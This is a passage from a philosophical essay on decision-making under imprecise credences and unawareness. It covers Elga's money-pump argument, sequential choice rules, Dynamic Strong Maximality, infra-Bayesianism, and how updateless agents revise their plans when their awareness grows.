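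The lack of a ranking therefore depends mostly on the width of the set, which is also the hardest part of the argument to defend. Mogensen admits that he can't prove that a reasonable set must be wide enough, and relies largely on intuition. Greaves and MacAskill have the opposite intuition about work on AI risk. They doubt that any reasonable set contains a function on which such work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

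Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that people may be unaware of a consequence because they haven't had time to work out what their knowledge implies. On that model, they can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until the remainder is unlikely to matter. More thinking could narrow the doctor's range for the effects of known facts, but it can't reveal facts that nobody has discovered.

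Disagreement within the set leaves the charities unranked only if she also accepts maximality or something similar. Suppose the wishes are worth exactly 0 under every function. With the widest range in the table, maximin would choose the wishes, because the nets could be worth −5.6. Minimax regret would choose the nets, because her largest regret would be 5.6 with the nets and 7.6 with the wishes. E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two options, but Mogensen notes that it may exclude the wishes from a longer list. A function that treats population growth as harmful, and so counts against the nets, may rank family planning above both.

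Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under maximality a tiny change in the evidence can turn "no ranking" into a definite preference. Suppose an act would at worst add a nanosecond of torture in expectation, and at best prevent an enormous amount. Maximality doesn't rank it above doing nothing. Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. For an action whose range of expected values includes 0, one simple measure of how much better it is than doing nothing is

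(lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

Applied to the nets' advantage over the wishes, this gives 0.15 for the widest range in the table and 0.91 for the middle one. The doctor would have a weak reason to choose the nets in the first case and a strong one in the second.

Clifton objects that comparing midpoints this way can reverse a ranking when the same background event is added to both options. Suppose option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four functions, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoint of A's range is 0 and that of B's is −1. If an event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on those functions will happen whichever option you choose, the midpoints become −1 for A and 0 for B. Taking the midpoint of the differences between A and B avoids this, but Clifton says it can rank options in a circle. DiGiovanni adds that the endpoints may be too vague to show even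 which option the measure favours.

Even maximality doesn't support the claim that no action is ever better than another. Elliott Thornley pointed out that if an option is best under none of the functions, some random mixture of other options usually beats it under all of them. The coin toss that beat the doctor's mixed treatment is an example. In the comments on *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley conceded that a proposed test for identifying such options doesn't work. So the claim is probably too strong in principle, but the doctor may not be able to tell which of her options are exceptions.

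## Sequential choice and money pumps

Under maximality, the doctor can give to either charity without making a mistake by her own standards. But a series of choices can be a mistake even when each choice in it is permissible. Elga uses such a series to argue that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. If he is right, DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness also fails, because it relies on sets of probability functions. A July 2026 EA Forum post cited Elga as a reason not to worry about that argument.

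### Two bets that nobody should refuse together

Someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

You value money in proportion to its amount, you know in advance that both offers are coming, and your opinion about H won't change between them. If you take both bets, you gain $5 whatever happens. You don't have to take both, since someone nearly certain of H would expect to do better with Bet B alone. But refusing both leaves you $5 worse off than taking both, so Elga thinks a rational person must take at least one.

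Anyone with a single probability p for H will accept at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Suppose instead that your interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If you apply maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately, you may refuse Bet A and then Bet B.

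Elga says that a similar pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. For the doctor, whose credence in a parasite is the interval from 0.05 to 0.4, the first bet could lose $80 if there is a parasite and win $20 if there isn't, and the second could win $85 if there is a parasite and lose $15 if there isn't. Taking both bets would again gain $5 in either case.

### The repairs that Elga rejects

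A defender of imprecise credences needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves some single bets optional. The midpoint rule does only the first. Under it, you bet as if your credence in H were 0.45, so you must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga objects that if your evidence doesn't fix a credence of 0.45, it can't fix a price of $45 either. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012), he accepts Sarah Moss's point that the rule is even worse than he had thought, because people who follow it may bet in ways that fit no single probability function. For example, if your interval for each of three rival causes ran from 0 to 1, you would pay $50 for a $100 ticket on each, or $150 in total for a certain $100.

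Another proposal is that acting narrows your credences. When you refuse Bet A, you drop the credence functions on which it was favourable, which leaves credences from 0.6 to 0.8, and you then accept Bet B. But then putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

You could leave your credences alone and plan to accept Bet B whenever you refuse Bet A. Or you could say that each refusal is permissible but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose that in one situation Sally has refused Bet A, and in another nobody has offered it to her. Her beliefs and the payoffs of Bet B are the same in both, so Elga concludes that refusing Bet B can't be irrational in one and permissible in the other. Sally would have a reason to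 keep a plan if breaking it upset her, but by stipulation it doesn't. Elga therefore finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible as a rule of rationality than a rule against breaking mirrors.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

You never choose between taking both bets and refusing both. As Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, you first decide only about Bet A and then only about Bet B. Refusing both therefore doesn't break the usual rule against choosing an option that is worse in every case than another available option.

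Chandler also proves that maximin passes Elga's test if you are sure that you will still follow it at the second bet. With an interval of 0.1 to 0.8, you can reason backwards:

1. If you take Bet A, you will then take Bet B, because both together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5.
2. If you refuse Bet A, you will also refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50.
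3. So taking Bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and you should take it.

Elga concedes this in his errata, where he credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the same point. But Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still fail, because they leave open whether you will take Bet B. If you think your choice about Bet A won't affect how likely you are to take Bet B, refusing Bet A is best under the function that gives H a probability of 0.8. When you are later offered Bet B, refusing it is best under the function that gives H a probability of 0.1.

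Moss's reply relies on her view that people rarely change which credence function they act on. If you refuse Bet A because you identify with a function that puts H above 0.6, you will normally go on to take Bet B. This resembles the narrowing proposal, except that your credal set stays the same. You might still change your mind between the bets and refuse both, but Moss denies that this must be irrational.

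Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to meet all of Elga's demands. When you consider Bet A, you know that your later self may take or refuse Bet B and will ignore what you did before. You risk ending up with neither bet if you refuse Bet A, but taking it guarantees a permissible combination whatever your later self does. Under Sud's rule, you therefore choose the act that guarantees a permissible sequence, if there is one. The rule treats Sally's two situations alike because it is purely forward-looking. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

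Sud proves that the rule works for any series of choices between two bets on the same proposition, but constructs a harder case. Michael, whose credence interval for H is 0 to 1, picks one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. In the table, the first amount is his total if H is true, and the second is his total if H is false.

| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
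| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

Doors 1 and 5 are worse than doors 2 and 6 whether or not H is true. Doors 2 and 4 are worse than doors 3 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 are worse than doors 2 and 6. So each first door could lead to a bad combination. Looking ahead doesn't help Michael find a safe first door, because each of the three doors at the second stage is best under some credence function in his set.

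### Why ambiguity aversion leads to reversals

The defence of maximin also has a weakness, because maximin can require people to pay to avoid free evidence. A newer argument turns this into a money pump, in which people pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what they would be offered. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains the idea with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

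In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) aim to show that sensitivity to ambiguity makes people exploitable by money pumps. Suppose H is "this fair coin lands heads" and U is a more ambiguous hypothesis that you have only just thought of. You are ambiguity-averse if, for the same prizes, you prefer a bet on H to a bet on U and a bet against H to a bet against U. If U were the less ambiguous of the two, the same preferences would make you ambiguity-seeking.

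The argument assumes that your preferences are transitive and complete, both before and after you learn something. Preferences are complete if you can rank any two bets or call them equally good. The argument also assumes what Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, which is that after you learn something, your preferences depend only on the payoffs in the states that remain possible. If you learn that the winning lottery number is 5 or 18, what your ticket would have paid on 7 no longer matters. Learning Elimination is weaker than Savage's sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse people reject, because it doesn't restrict your preferences before you learn anything. It is compatible with maximin.

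The proof compares four $100 bets:

| State | On H | On U | Against H | Against U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Only H true | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Only U true | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Both false | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose you are about to learn whether H and U have the same truth value. If you learn that they do, only the first and last rows remain. The bets on H and U then pay the same, so you are indifferent between them, and likewise between the bets against H and U.

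If the truth values differ, only the two middle rows remain. Would you then prefer the bet on H to the bet on U?

- If not, you started by preferring the bet on H to the bet on U, but you will lose that preference whichever answer you get.
- If so, look at the middle rows again. The bet on H now pays the same as the bet against U, and the bet on U pays the same as the bet against H. You must therefore prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. You started with the opposite preference, and you will lose it whichever answer you get.

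In either case, you can foresee that a preference you have now will disappear or reverse. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it applies however we represent your uncertainty.

### From a reversal to a loss

Suppose you follow maximin and give U a credence interval of 0.3 to 0.7. A $100 ticket on heads is worth $50 to you, and one on U is worth $30. After either announcement, your interval for heads is also 0.3 to 0.7, so each ticket is worth $30.

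Now suppose you hold the heads ticket with a $1 fee attached, which makes it worth $49. You can pay an extra $1 to keep it and skip the announcement, or you can hear the announcement and then choose between your ticket and a ticket on U with no fee. If you listen, your ticket will be worth $29 and the other $30, so you will switch. But a ticket on U is now worth much less to you than a heads ticket with a $2 fee, so you pay the extra dollar, even though you could have kept your ticket without paying it by listening and then not switching.

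This reasoning is called sophisticated choice: people predict their later choices and take them into account now. Philosophers distinguish it from three other approaches. Myopic choosers treat each offer as if it were the last. Naive choosers start the plan that looks best without considering whether they will stick to it. Resolute choosers pick the best plan at the start and carry it out, even if they would later prefer to do something else.

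Elga and Gustafsson use a second problem for myopic and naive choosers. You hold a ticket on U with a $1 bonus and can swap it for the heads ticket with the $1 fee. You then hear the announcement and can swap back to a ticket on U without the bonus. A naive chooser makes the first swap, intending to keep the heads ticket, then makes the second. The next table shows what people who follow maximin do in each case.

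| Way of choosing | Elga's two bets | First ticket problem | Second ticket problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses both | Listens, then switches to U | Loses the bonus |
| Naive | Takes both | Listens, then switches to U | Loses the bonus |
| Sophisticated | Takes both | Pays the extra fee | Keeps the ticket and bonus |
| Resolute | Takes both | Listens and keeps heads | Switches to heads and keeps it |

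Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already shown that naive ambiguity-averse people can choose a dominated series of acts, but they thought sophisticated choice avoided this. The first ticket problem shows that it doesn't always do so. The problem also relies less on foresight than ordinary backward induction, which assumes that people would trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational move. Here, paying the fee ends the problem, so people need to trust only the choices they could reach by acting rationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* uses the same device against cyclic preferences like the academic's.

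The result covers maximin and many other rules that give a complete ranking, if the person would pay something to avoid ambiguity. It doesn't cover people who use ambiguity only to break exact ties. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a full case against ambiguity sensitivity would need to show that suitable preferences without it escape money pumps, and to answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

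### When preferences are incomplete

The proof doesn't apply to someone who follows maximality and finds some options incomparable. For such people, Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate argument that incomplete preferences are exploitable too. The doctor's $100 bet on a parasite, which is worth between $5 and $40 to her, shows how such a money pump can work. If she has $21, she may swap it for the bet, since neither is better. She may then swap the bet for $20 for the same reason, which leaves her a dollar poorer after two permissible trades.

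Nothing requires the doctor to make these trades, so this pump is weaker than the one for ambiguity aversion. Gustafsson also has a version meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of caution, which says roughly that you should avoid facing a later choice that could leave you worse off and couldn't leave you better off. But if the doctor trusts herself to refuse the $20, she has little reason to avoid being offered it.

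She can refuse it if she remembers what she gave up. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, she won't accept $20 after turning down $21. The essay discusses a common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy axioms such as completeness. It replies that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, one of which is probably false.

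### Should only the future count?

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the assumption as decision-tree separability. On this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on what you did or turned down earlier. Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers all respect it, but resolute choosers reject it, and so does the doctor if she treats the forgone $21 as a reason to refuse the $20.

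Sally's case is the main argument for separability. It resembles the advice to ignore sunk costs. Sud explores a variant in which Annie decides about Bet A and her twin, who cares only about Annie's money, decides about Bet B. Sud's rule lets Annie refuse Bet A in this variant but not when she will make both decisions, although the payoffs are the same. Sud replies that we do judge two refusals by one person differently from one refusal each by two people. If so, whether a series of choices is rational doesn't depend only on money, even when the people involved care only about money.

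Rejecting separability is harder for ambiguity-averse people than for people with incomplete preferences. To escape the first ticket problem, a resolute follower of maximin must keep a ticket she now values at $29 when she could have one she values at $30. Her plan saved her a fee earlier, but following it now means taking the option she likes less. The doctor faces no such conflict when she refuses the $20. She doesn't prefer the $20 to the bet, so she uses her memory only to settle a choice her preferences had left open.

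Elga could reply that if rationality leaves the choice open, it also permits the doctor to take the $20, whatever she remembers. She could accept this and treat her policy as a useful habit rather than a requirement. She would then have to say that refusing both of Elga's bets is also permissible, though she would never do it. Elga finds this absurd but admits that he has no further argument against it. For a person deciding how to act, it seems enough to have a reliable way to avoid the loss without ever having to choose a worse option.

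### Losses that nobody could foresee

A money pump is evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows in advance what choices are coming. Gustafsson points out that you can lose money to a better-informed trader without being irrational. Sud makes the same point about Elga's bets. If nobody tells Annie about Bet B until she has refused Bet A, she can reasonably refuse both, even though she would have done better to take both.

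Unawareness often leaves people in Annie's position. Suppose that on Monday the doctor has credence 0.6 that the cause is a virus and 0.4 that it is a bacterium, and she pays $59 for a ticket worth $100 if it is a virus. On Tuesday she realizes that the cause could be a parasite. Her credence in a virus drops to the range 0.36 to 0.57, so she gladly sells the ticket for $58. She has lost a dollar whatever the cause turns out to be, and a trader who had thought of parasites all along could have arranged both trades.

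If she had given the parasite a credence of exactly 0.15 on Tuesday, she would have valued the ticket at $51 and still sold it, so her imprecision isn't to blame for the loss. Sophisticated choice couldn't have prevented it either, because she couldn't have predicted the sale without thinking of the hypothesis that led to it. She can see the loss only in hindsight, and it gives her no reason to think that her preferences on either day were irrational.

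She no longer has this excuse once she has thought of the parasite. "The patient has a parasite" can then take the place of U in the ticket problems, with an event of known probability 0.2 as H. If she follows maximin and someone explains every offer in advance, she can't blame her losses on unawareness.

She may also have had some warning on Monday from her hospital's count of missed diagnoses. She could then have reserved a credence of 0.15 for "something else" without having any particular illness in mind. If she had kept the old ratio between her credences in a virus and a bacterium, she would have valued the ticket at $51 and declined to pay $59 for it.

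## Whether choosing whole policies answers the money pumps

Elga's two bets catch people who apply maximality to each bet separately. You could instead apply it once, at the start, to the four policies you might follow. With an interval of 0.1 to 0.8 for H, they compare as follows:

| Policy | H true | H false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take only Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
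| Take only Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Taking both bets has a higher expected value than refusing both under every probability function, so maximality forbids refusing both and permits the other three policies. More generally, if one policy pays less than another in every state, every probability function gives the first a lower expected value, so maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all reject it. If you choose a policy these rules permit and carry it out, you can't suffer a certain loss that another policy would have avoided.

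This also helps Michael, who couldn't find a safe first door by looking ahead. Three of his nine combinations of doors are worse than some other combination whether or not H is true. He can choose any of the other six, as long as he remembers his choice when he reaches the second set of doors.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that lets people reconsider their plans as they go. It builds on strong maximality, a choice rule from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong maximality eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

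- It is strongly maximal among the plans available now.
- No other such plan was strictly better than it at an earlier point.

Suppose the doctor has swapped $21 for her bet on a parasite, and someone offers her $20 for the bet. She finds neither the bet nor the $20 better, so the first condition allows the trade. The second condition forbids it, because keeping the $21 was better than ending up with $20.

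Petersen assumes that preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is never better than the first. This is weaker than transitivity. When people know what each choice leads to, he proves that a plan is permissible at the start exactly when the rest of it is still permissible at each later point it reaches. So they never end up with something worse than another outcome they could have had. Under uncertainty, his proof for people who simply pick the best-looking plan at each step needs three further assumptions:

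- **Material Planning:** a plan specifies what to do after each possible event, and its value is the average of what follows, weighted by probability.
- **Preference Stability:** preferences between plans stay the same as events unfold.
- **Plan-Independent Probabilities:** the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the person plans to do after it.

People who reason backwards from the last choice don't need the third assumption.

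However, in Petersen's proofs, probabilities are precise and the incompleteness comes from people's values, so the proofs don't directly cover credal sets. This matters in cases of dilation, such as Molinari's version of White's coin. There, refusing the bet after both announcements is a dominated policy, because betting after both is worth $5 under every probability function in the set. But refusing after either announcement is acceptable if you would have bet after the other. So if you check only the branch you are on, you may refuse the bet whichever announcement you hear. To rule this out, you have to decide what you would do on both branches and stick to it.

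### How much authority the earlier perspective needs

Lukas Finnveden asked DiGiovanni about someone with imprecise credences who lists the undominated plans at every step, picks one by some further criterion, takes its first action and then starts again. DiGiovanni agreed that this person would probably be inconsistent over time. To avoid that, they would also have to rule out any plans still open to them that were dominated from their prior perspective.

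This is weaker than being updateless, which can require an agent to go against their present credences. On DiGiovanni's proposal, the agent uses their earlier perspective only to choose among options that are permissible from their present one, as when the doctor refuses the $20.

### Does every good policy come from a single prior?

A critic can object that anyone who avoids dominated policies is behaving like an ordinary Bayesian. According to complete-class theorems, a policy maximises expected utility under some single prior if no other policy or random mixture of policies does better in every state. For example, someone who takes only Bet A acts as if H had a probability of 0.4 or less, and someone who takes both bets acts as if it were between 0.4 and 0.6.

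The theorems would fail without the random mixtures. Michael's nine combinations include doors 3 and 4, which pay $12 if H is true and $3 if it is false. None of the other eight is better in both cases. But if he tossed a coin to choose either doors 1 and 4 or doors 1 and 6, he would average $12 if H is true and $4 if it is false, so no prior makes doors 3 and 4 his best choice.

John Wentworth similarly objected to Petersen that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. He describes a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may walk towards the water next time. The mule need not be indifferent either, since a slightly larger bucket of water might not settle its choice.

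Finnveden argues that the single prior must belong to your credal set, and DiGiovanni disagrees. Finnveden reasons that you should give some probability to being asked to bet on any question, so your policy has to include odds for all those bets. The odds must match the prior, or the policy wouldn't maximise expected value under it. You may also bet only at odds your credal set allows.

DiGiovanni replies that the prior is just a mathematical device for describing behaviour. If the reasonable credences in some claim run from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7, you may bet as if your credence were 0.5, although 0.5 isn't one of them. The reply seems right under maximality. If random mixtures are available, a policy that maximality permits must be best under some function in the set or some weighted average of those functions, but the average need not be in the set. Under E-admissibility, Finnveden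 would be right, because some function in the set must rank the policy first.

The dispute matters for someone who feels clueless about the distant future and works on animal welfare instead. They might change their plans a great deal after learning how people slaughter shrimp, but not at all after learning something that seems highly relevant to the long run. Finnveden doubts that any reasonable prior makes this whole policy best for total welfare. DiGiovanni answers that some reasonable priors may imply that the work has huge long-run benefits and others that it has huge long-run harms, so the expected long-run effects could be almost zero under an average of them.

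Finnveden also points out that you can sometimes compare policies when you can't compare actions. In his example, a friend plans to give $1,000 to research on AI alignment, but will give $2,000 if you call it good and nothing if you call it bad. You look into it and are equally likely to find a small point in favour or against. Suppose the value of each $1,000 ranges from −10 to 10 across your set, and your finding raises or lowers it by 0.1 under every function. Whatever you find, you still can't say whether the donation is good. But saying "good" after a favourable finding and "bad" after an unfavourable one is better than staying silent by 0.1 under every function.

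DiGiovanni replies that the research has its own side effects, so this policy may still be incomparable with never looking into the question. But the example does show that cluelessness about each individual action wouldn't make every policy permissible.

Even if the complete-class theorems are right about behaviour, imprecision still affects how people may choose. A person with a single prior needs a reason to hold that prior and must follow the policy that is best by it. A person with a credal set can choose among the surviving policies on other grounds, such as their worst cases or a moral rule, without believing the prior that would make the chosen policy best.

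### Updating so that the plan survives

People who follow maximin have a harder problem, because maximin ranks every option and so leaves no choice to be settled from an earlier perspective. In the first ticket problem, once you hear whether heads and U have the same truth value, you can swap your heads ticket and its $1 fee for a free ticket on U.

The best plan is slightly better than always keeping the heads ticket. If the truth values match, the two tickets pay the same, so you should switch and save the fee. If they differ, you should keep the heads ticket. Under this plan, you win $100 exactly when the coin lands heads and pay the fee half the time, so the plan is worth $49.50. But if you update every function, you will want to switch even if the truth values differ.

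Economists call a person's preferences dynamically consistent if, after updating, the person still prefers to follow the plan made beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, achieve this by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the functions. The selection depends on the person's preferences, the event they learn and the choices available. In the ticket problem, you could drop every function that gives U a probability above 0.6. The heads ticket would then be worth at least $39 and the ticket on U at least $30, so you would keep the heads ticket as planned.

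*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences and to rules based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for it.

The drawback is that two people with the same credal set and the same evidence may keep different functions because they faced different choices. If the remaining functions represent what someone believes, this difference is open to Elga's objection about the rain poncho, since a plan is not evidence about U. The objection has less force if the functions only summarise how the person will choose.

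Epstein and Schneider (2003) consider people who can't fully commit to a future course of action, and restrict the initial set instead. The set must be rectangular, which means that if you take the probabilities of the possible answers from one function in the set, and the credences after each answer from any others, the resulting function is also in the set. Maximin with prior-by-prior updating is then dynamically consistent for that sequence of questions.

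In the ticket problem, a rectangular set must include a function that gives U a probability of 0.3 if the truth values match and 0.7 if they differ. This function gives heads a probability of 0.3 in both cases. Your initial credence in heads would therefore run from 0.3 to 0.7, although you know the coin is fair. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* makes the general point that people may need priors that conflict with their objective information. Using the rectangular set removes the preference reversal, but it also removes your original preference for betting on the fair coin.

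### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set and changes what people carry forward when they update. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They considered learning programs whose exact hypotheses are all false because the world is too complex. A program like this might still learn a partial truth, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. It can represent that truth by the set of all probability functions that agree with it, and choose the policy with the best worst case over the set.

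To update, you turn each function into a pair (m, b). Here m is the function's probabilities for the states that remain possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1. The number b is the expected value of your policy on the branches you now know you are not on. If you then observe L, the pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the expected value under m of your policy outside L).

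An option's value under each pair is its expected payoff using m, plus b. In the ticket problem, suppose you planned to switch if the truth values matched, and you have just heard that they differ:

| Prior probability of U | b | Keep heads | Switch to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $15 | $15 + $34.50 = $49.50 | $15 + $15 = $30 |
| 0.7 | $35 | $35 + $14.50 = $49.50 | $35 + $35 = $70 |

The lowest value is $49.50 if you keep the heads ticket and $30 if you switch, so you keep it, as you planned. With a set of priors, b can change which function is the worst case, whereas with a single prior it would add the same amount to both options and you would choose as an ordinary Bayesian does.

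Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) with an equivalent update rule, and sees the main novelty as combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Recent work continues in that direction. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) introduces the theory using credal sets. Kosoy's *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* (2025) applies it to repeated choices between gambles, and she and Appel followed it with *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) is about how much computation such problems require.

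*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple problems. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two gambles, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that gamble also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which gamble paid out more often, but none to whether its world was risky.

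The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy it could have chosen had it known the true world.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
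| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, and much worse when most worlds were safe. That extra regret comes from worst-case reasoning, and an agent that reasons this way would incur it even if nobody ever offered it a money pump.

### Acting against your present assessment

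Keeping to a policy has a separate drawback. Like a resolute chooser, an updateless follower of maximin has to keep the heads ticket after hearing that the truth values differ, although the ticket on U now looks better. An infra-Bayesian's ranking favours keeping the heads ticket, but only because it includes $15 or $35 from a branch that is no longer possible, which violates Elga and Gustafsson's Learning Elimination.

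On the time-slice view of rationality, what you should do now depends only on your present perspective, so having made a plan earlier gives you no reason to follow it now. Fischer (2025), in *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*, applies this view to credences, making them depend on a person's total evidence and a fundamental set of priors rather than on previous credences. He argues that this makes the usual examples of dilation much less troubling. Someone who also accepts the time-slice view of choice could switch to the ticket on U and deny that the resulting loss shows irrationality, since they didn't choose that loss from any single perspective.

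## Which policy to choose after awareness grows

The owner of the heads ticket could plan in advance because she knew both announcements she might hear. Nobody can plan this way for something they haven't conceived of. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models this limit in a program that learns by trial and error. The program's policy for each round covers only the states it knew about before the round began, so the program has no instructions for a state it discovers during the round.

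She could avoid such gaps by giving every coherent hypothesis some probability from the start, but Greco (2025) objects in *Humility and Complexity* that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could do this. Suspecting that something is missing doesn't help much either, because she doesn't know which models she has left out. If she did, *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out, she could give them a little probability.

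She might instead add a general clause to her policy, such as "if something happens that I can't explain, play safe". This can be useful when nobody is predicting her, but it fails in Chicken. Alice's policy was to dare regardless, because her opponent would foresee this and swerve. Suppose she adds that if the opponent dares anyway, she will assume she has overlooked something and swerve. The opponent will foresee that too, so he will dare, and she will score −1 instead of 0.

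### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé and colleagues describe two ways for an updateless agent to respond when her awareness grows. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and carries on with her plan. This keeps her consistent over time, but the plan may leave out something important. It may also become impossible to follow, for example if she discovers a rule of the game that forbids her next move. She would then have to become open-minded or find the closest plan she can still carry out.

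An open-minded agent revises her prior to the credences she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior, out of those that fit what she has already done. She doesn't condition the revised prior on what she has observed, so she is still updateless.

In the example, Alice first thinks of a "crazy" opponent, one who dares whatever her policy is, when she sees her opponent dare. If she planned to dare and conditioned on this observation, she would conclude that he is crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved. She would then swerve to avoid a crash, however rare crazy opponents are. The open-minded Alice instead asks what prior probability p she should have given to meeting a crazy opponent.

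| Alice's policy if the opponent dares | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should swerve if p is above 0.1. She loses 1 by swerving against a normal opponent and 9 by daring against a crazy one, so the expected losses are equal when a tenth of opponents are crazy.

The "crazy" opponent may have reasons for what he does. He might like crashing or, in a more realistic bargaining problem, he might have committed himself because of an idea of fairness she has never thought of.

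### When the revised prior is a set

Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should choose p. The principle of indifference would make it 0.5, but they call this example unrealistic. They suggest she might think about the evolutionary processes that could have shaped her opponents. Keeping the ratios between her old credences wouldn't determine p either, so she may only be able to narrow it to a range.

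Suppose, as an extension of their example, that her interval for p is 0.02 to 0.4. The expected score is then −4 to −0.2 for daring and −1 for swerving, and the decision rules disagree:

- Maximality permits both policies, because daring is better when p is 0.02 and swerving is better when p is 0.4.
- Maximin selects swerving, because −1 is better than −4.
- Minimax regret also selects swerving, which can fall short of the better policy by at most 0.8, while daring can fall short by 3.
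- A weighted average of the worst and best cases selects daring if the weight on the worst case is below about 0.21.

If Alice follows maximality, she can't do what the definition of an open-minded agent requires, because neither policy is best. It is then unclear whether her commitment still holds. She could say it has lapsed, since she committed to daring only because she thought it was the best policy, and she no longer thinks so. Or she could say it stands, since she hasn't found a policy that is better under every function in her set.

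Maximality implies only that neither policy would be a mistake by her revised prior, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these answers over another. The policies also aren't tied, because neither would become better than the other if swerving scored −0.9 instead of −1.

### Bewley's inertia

If Alice keeps her commitment, she follows a rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986. As *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains, Bewley's inertia assumption is that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they consider. Bewley introduced it to stop people with incomplete preferences from making an inconsistent series of choices. Much of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002) is about making the assumption precise and defending its rationality.

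With inertia, Alice keeps daring as long as her interval for p includes a value of 0.1 or less. She would switch to swerving if the interval were 0.12 to 0.4.

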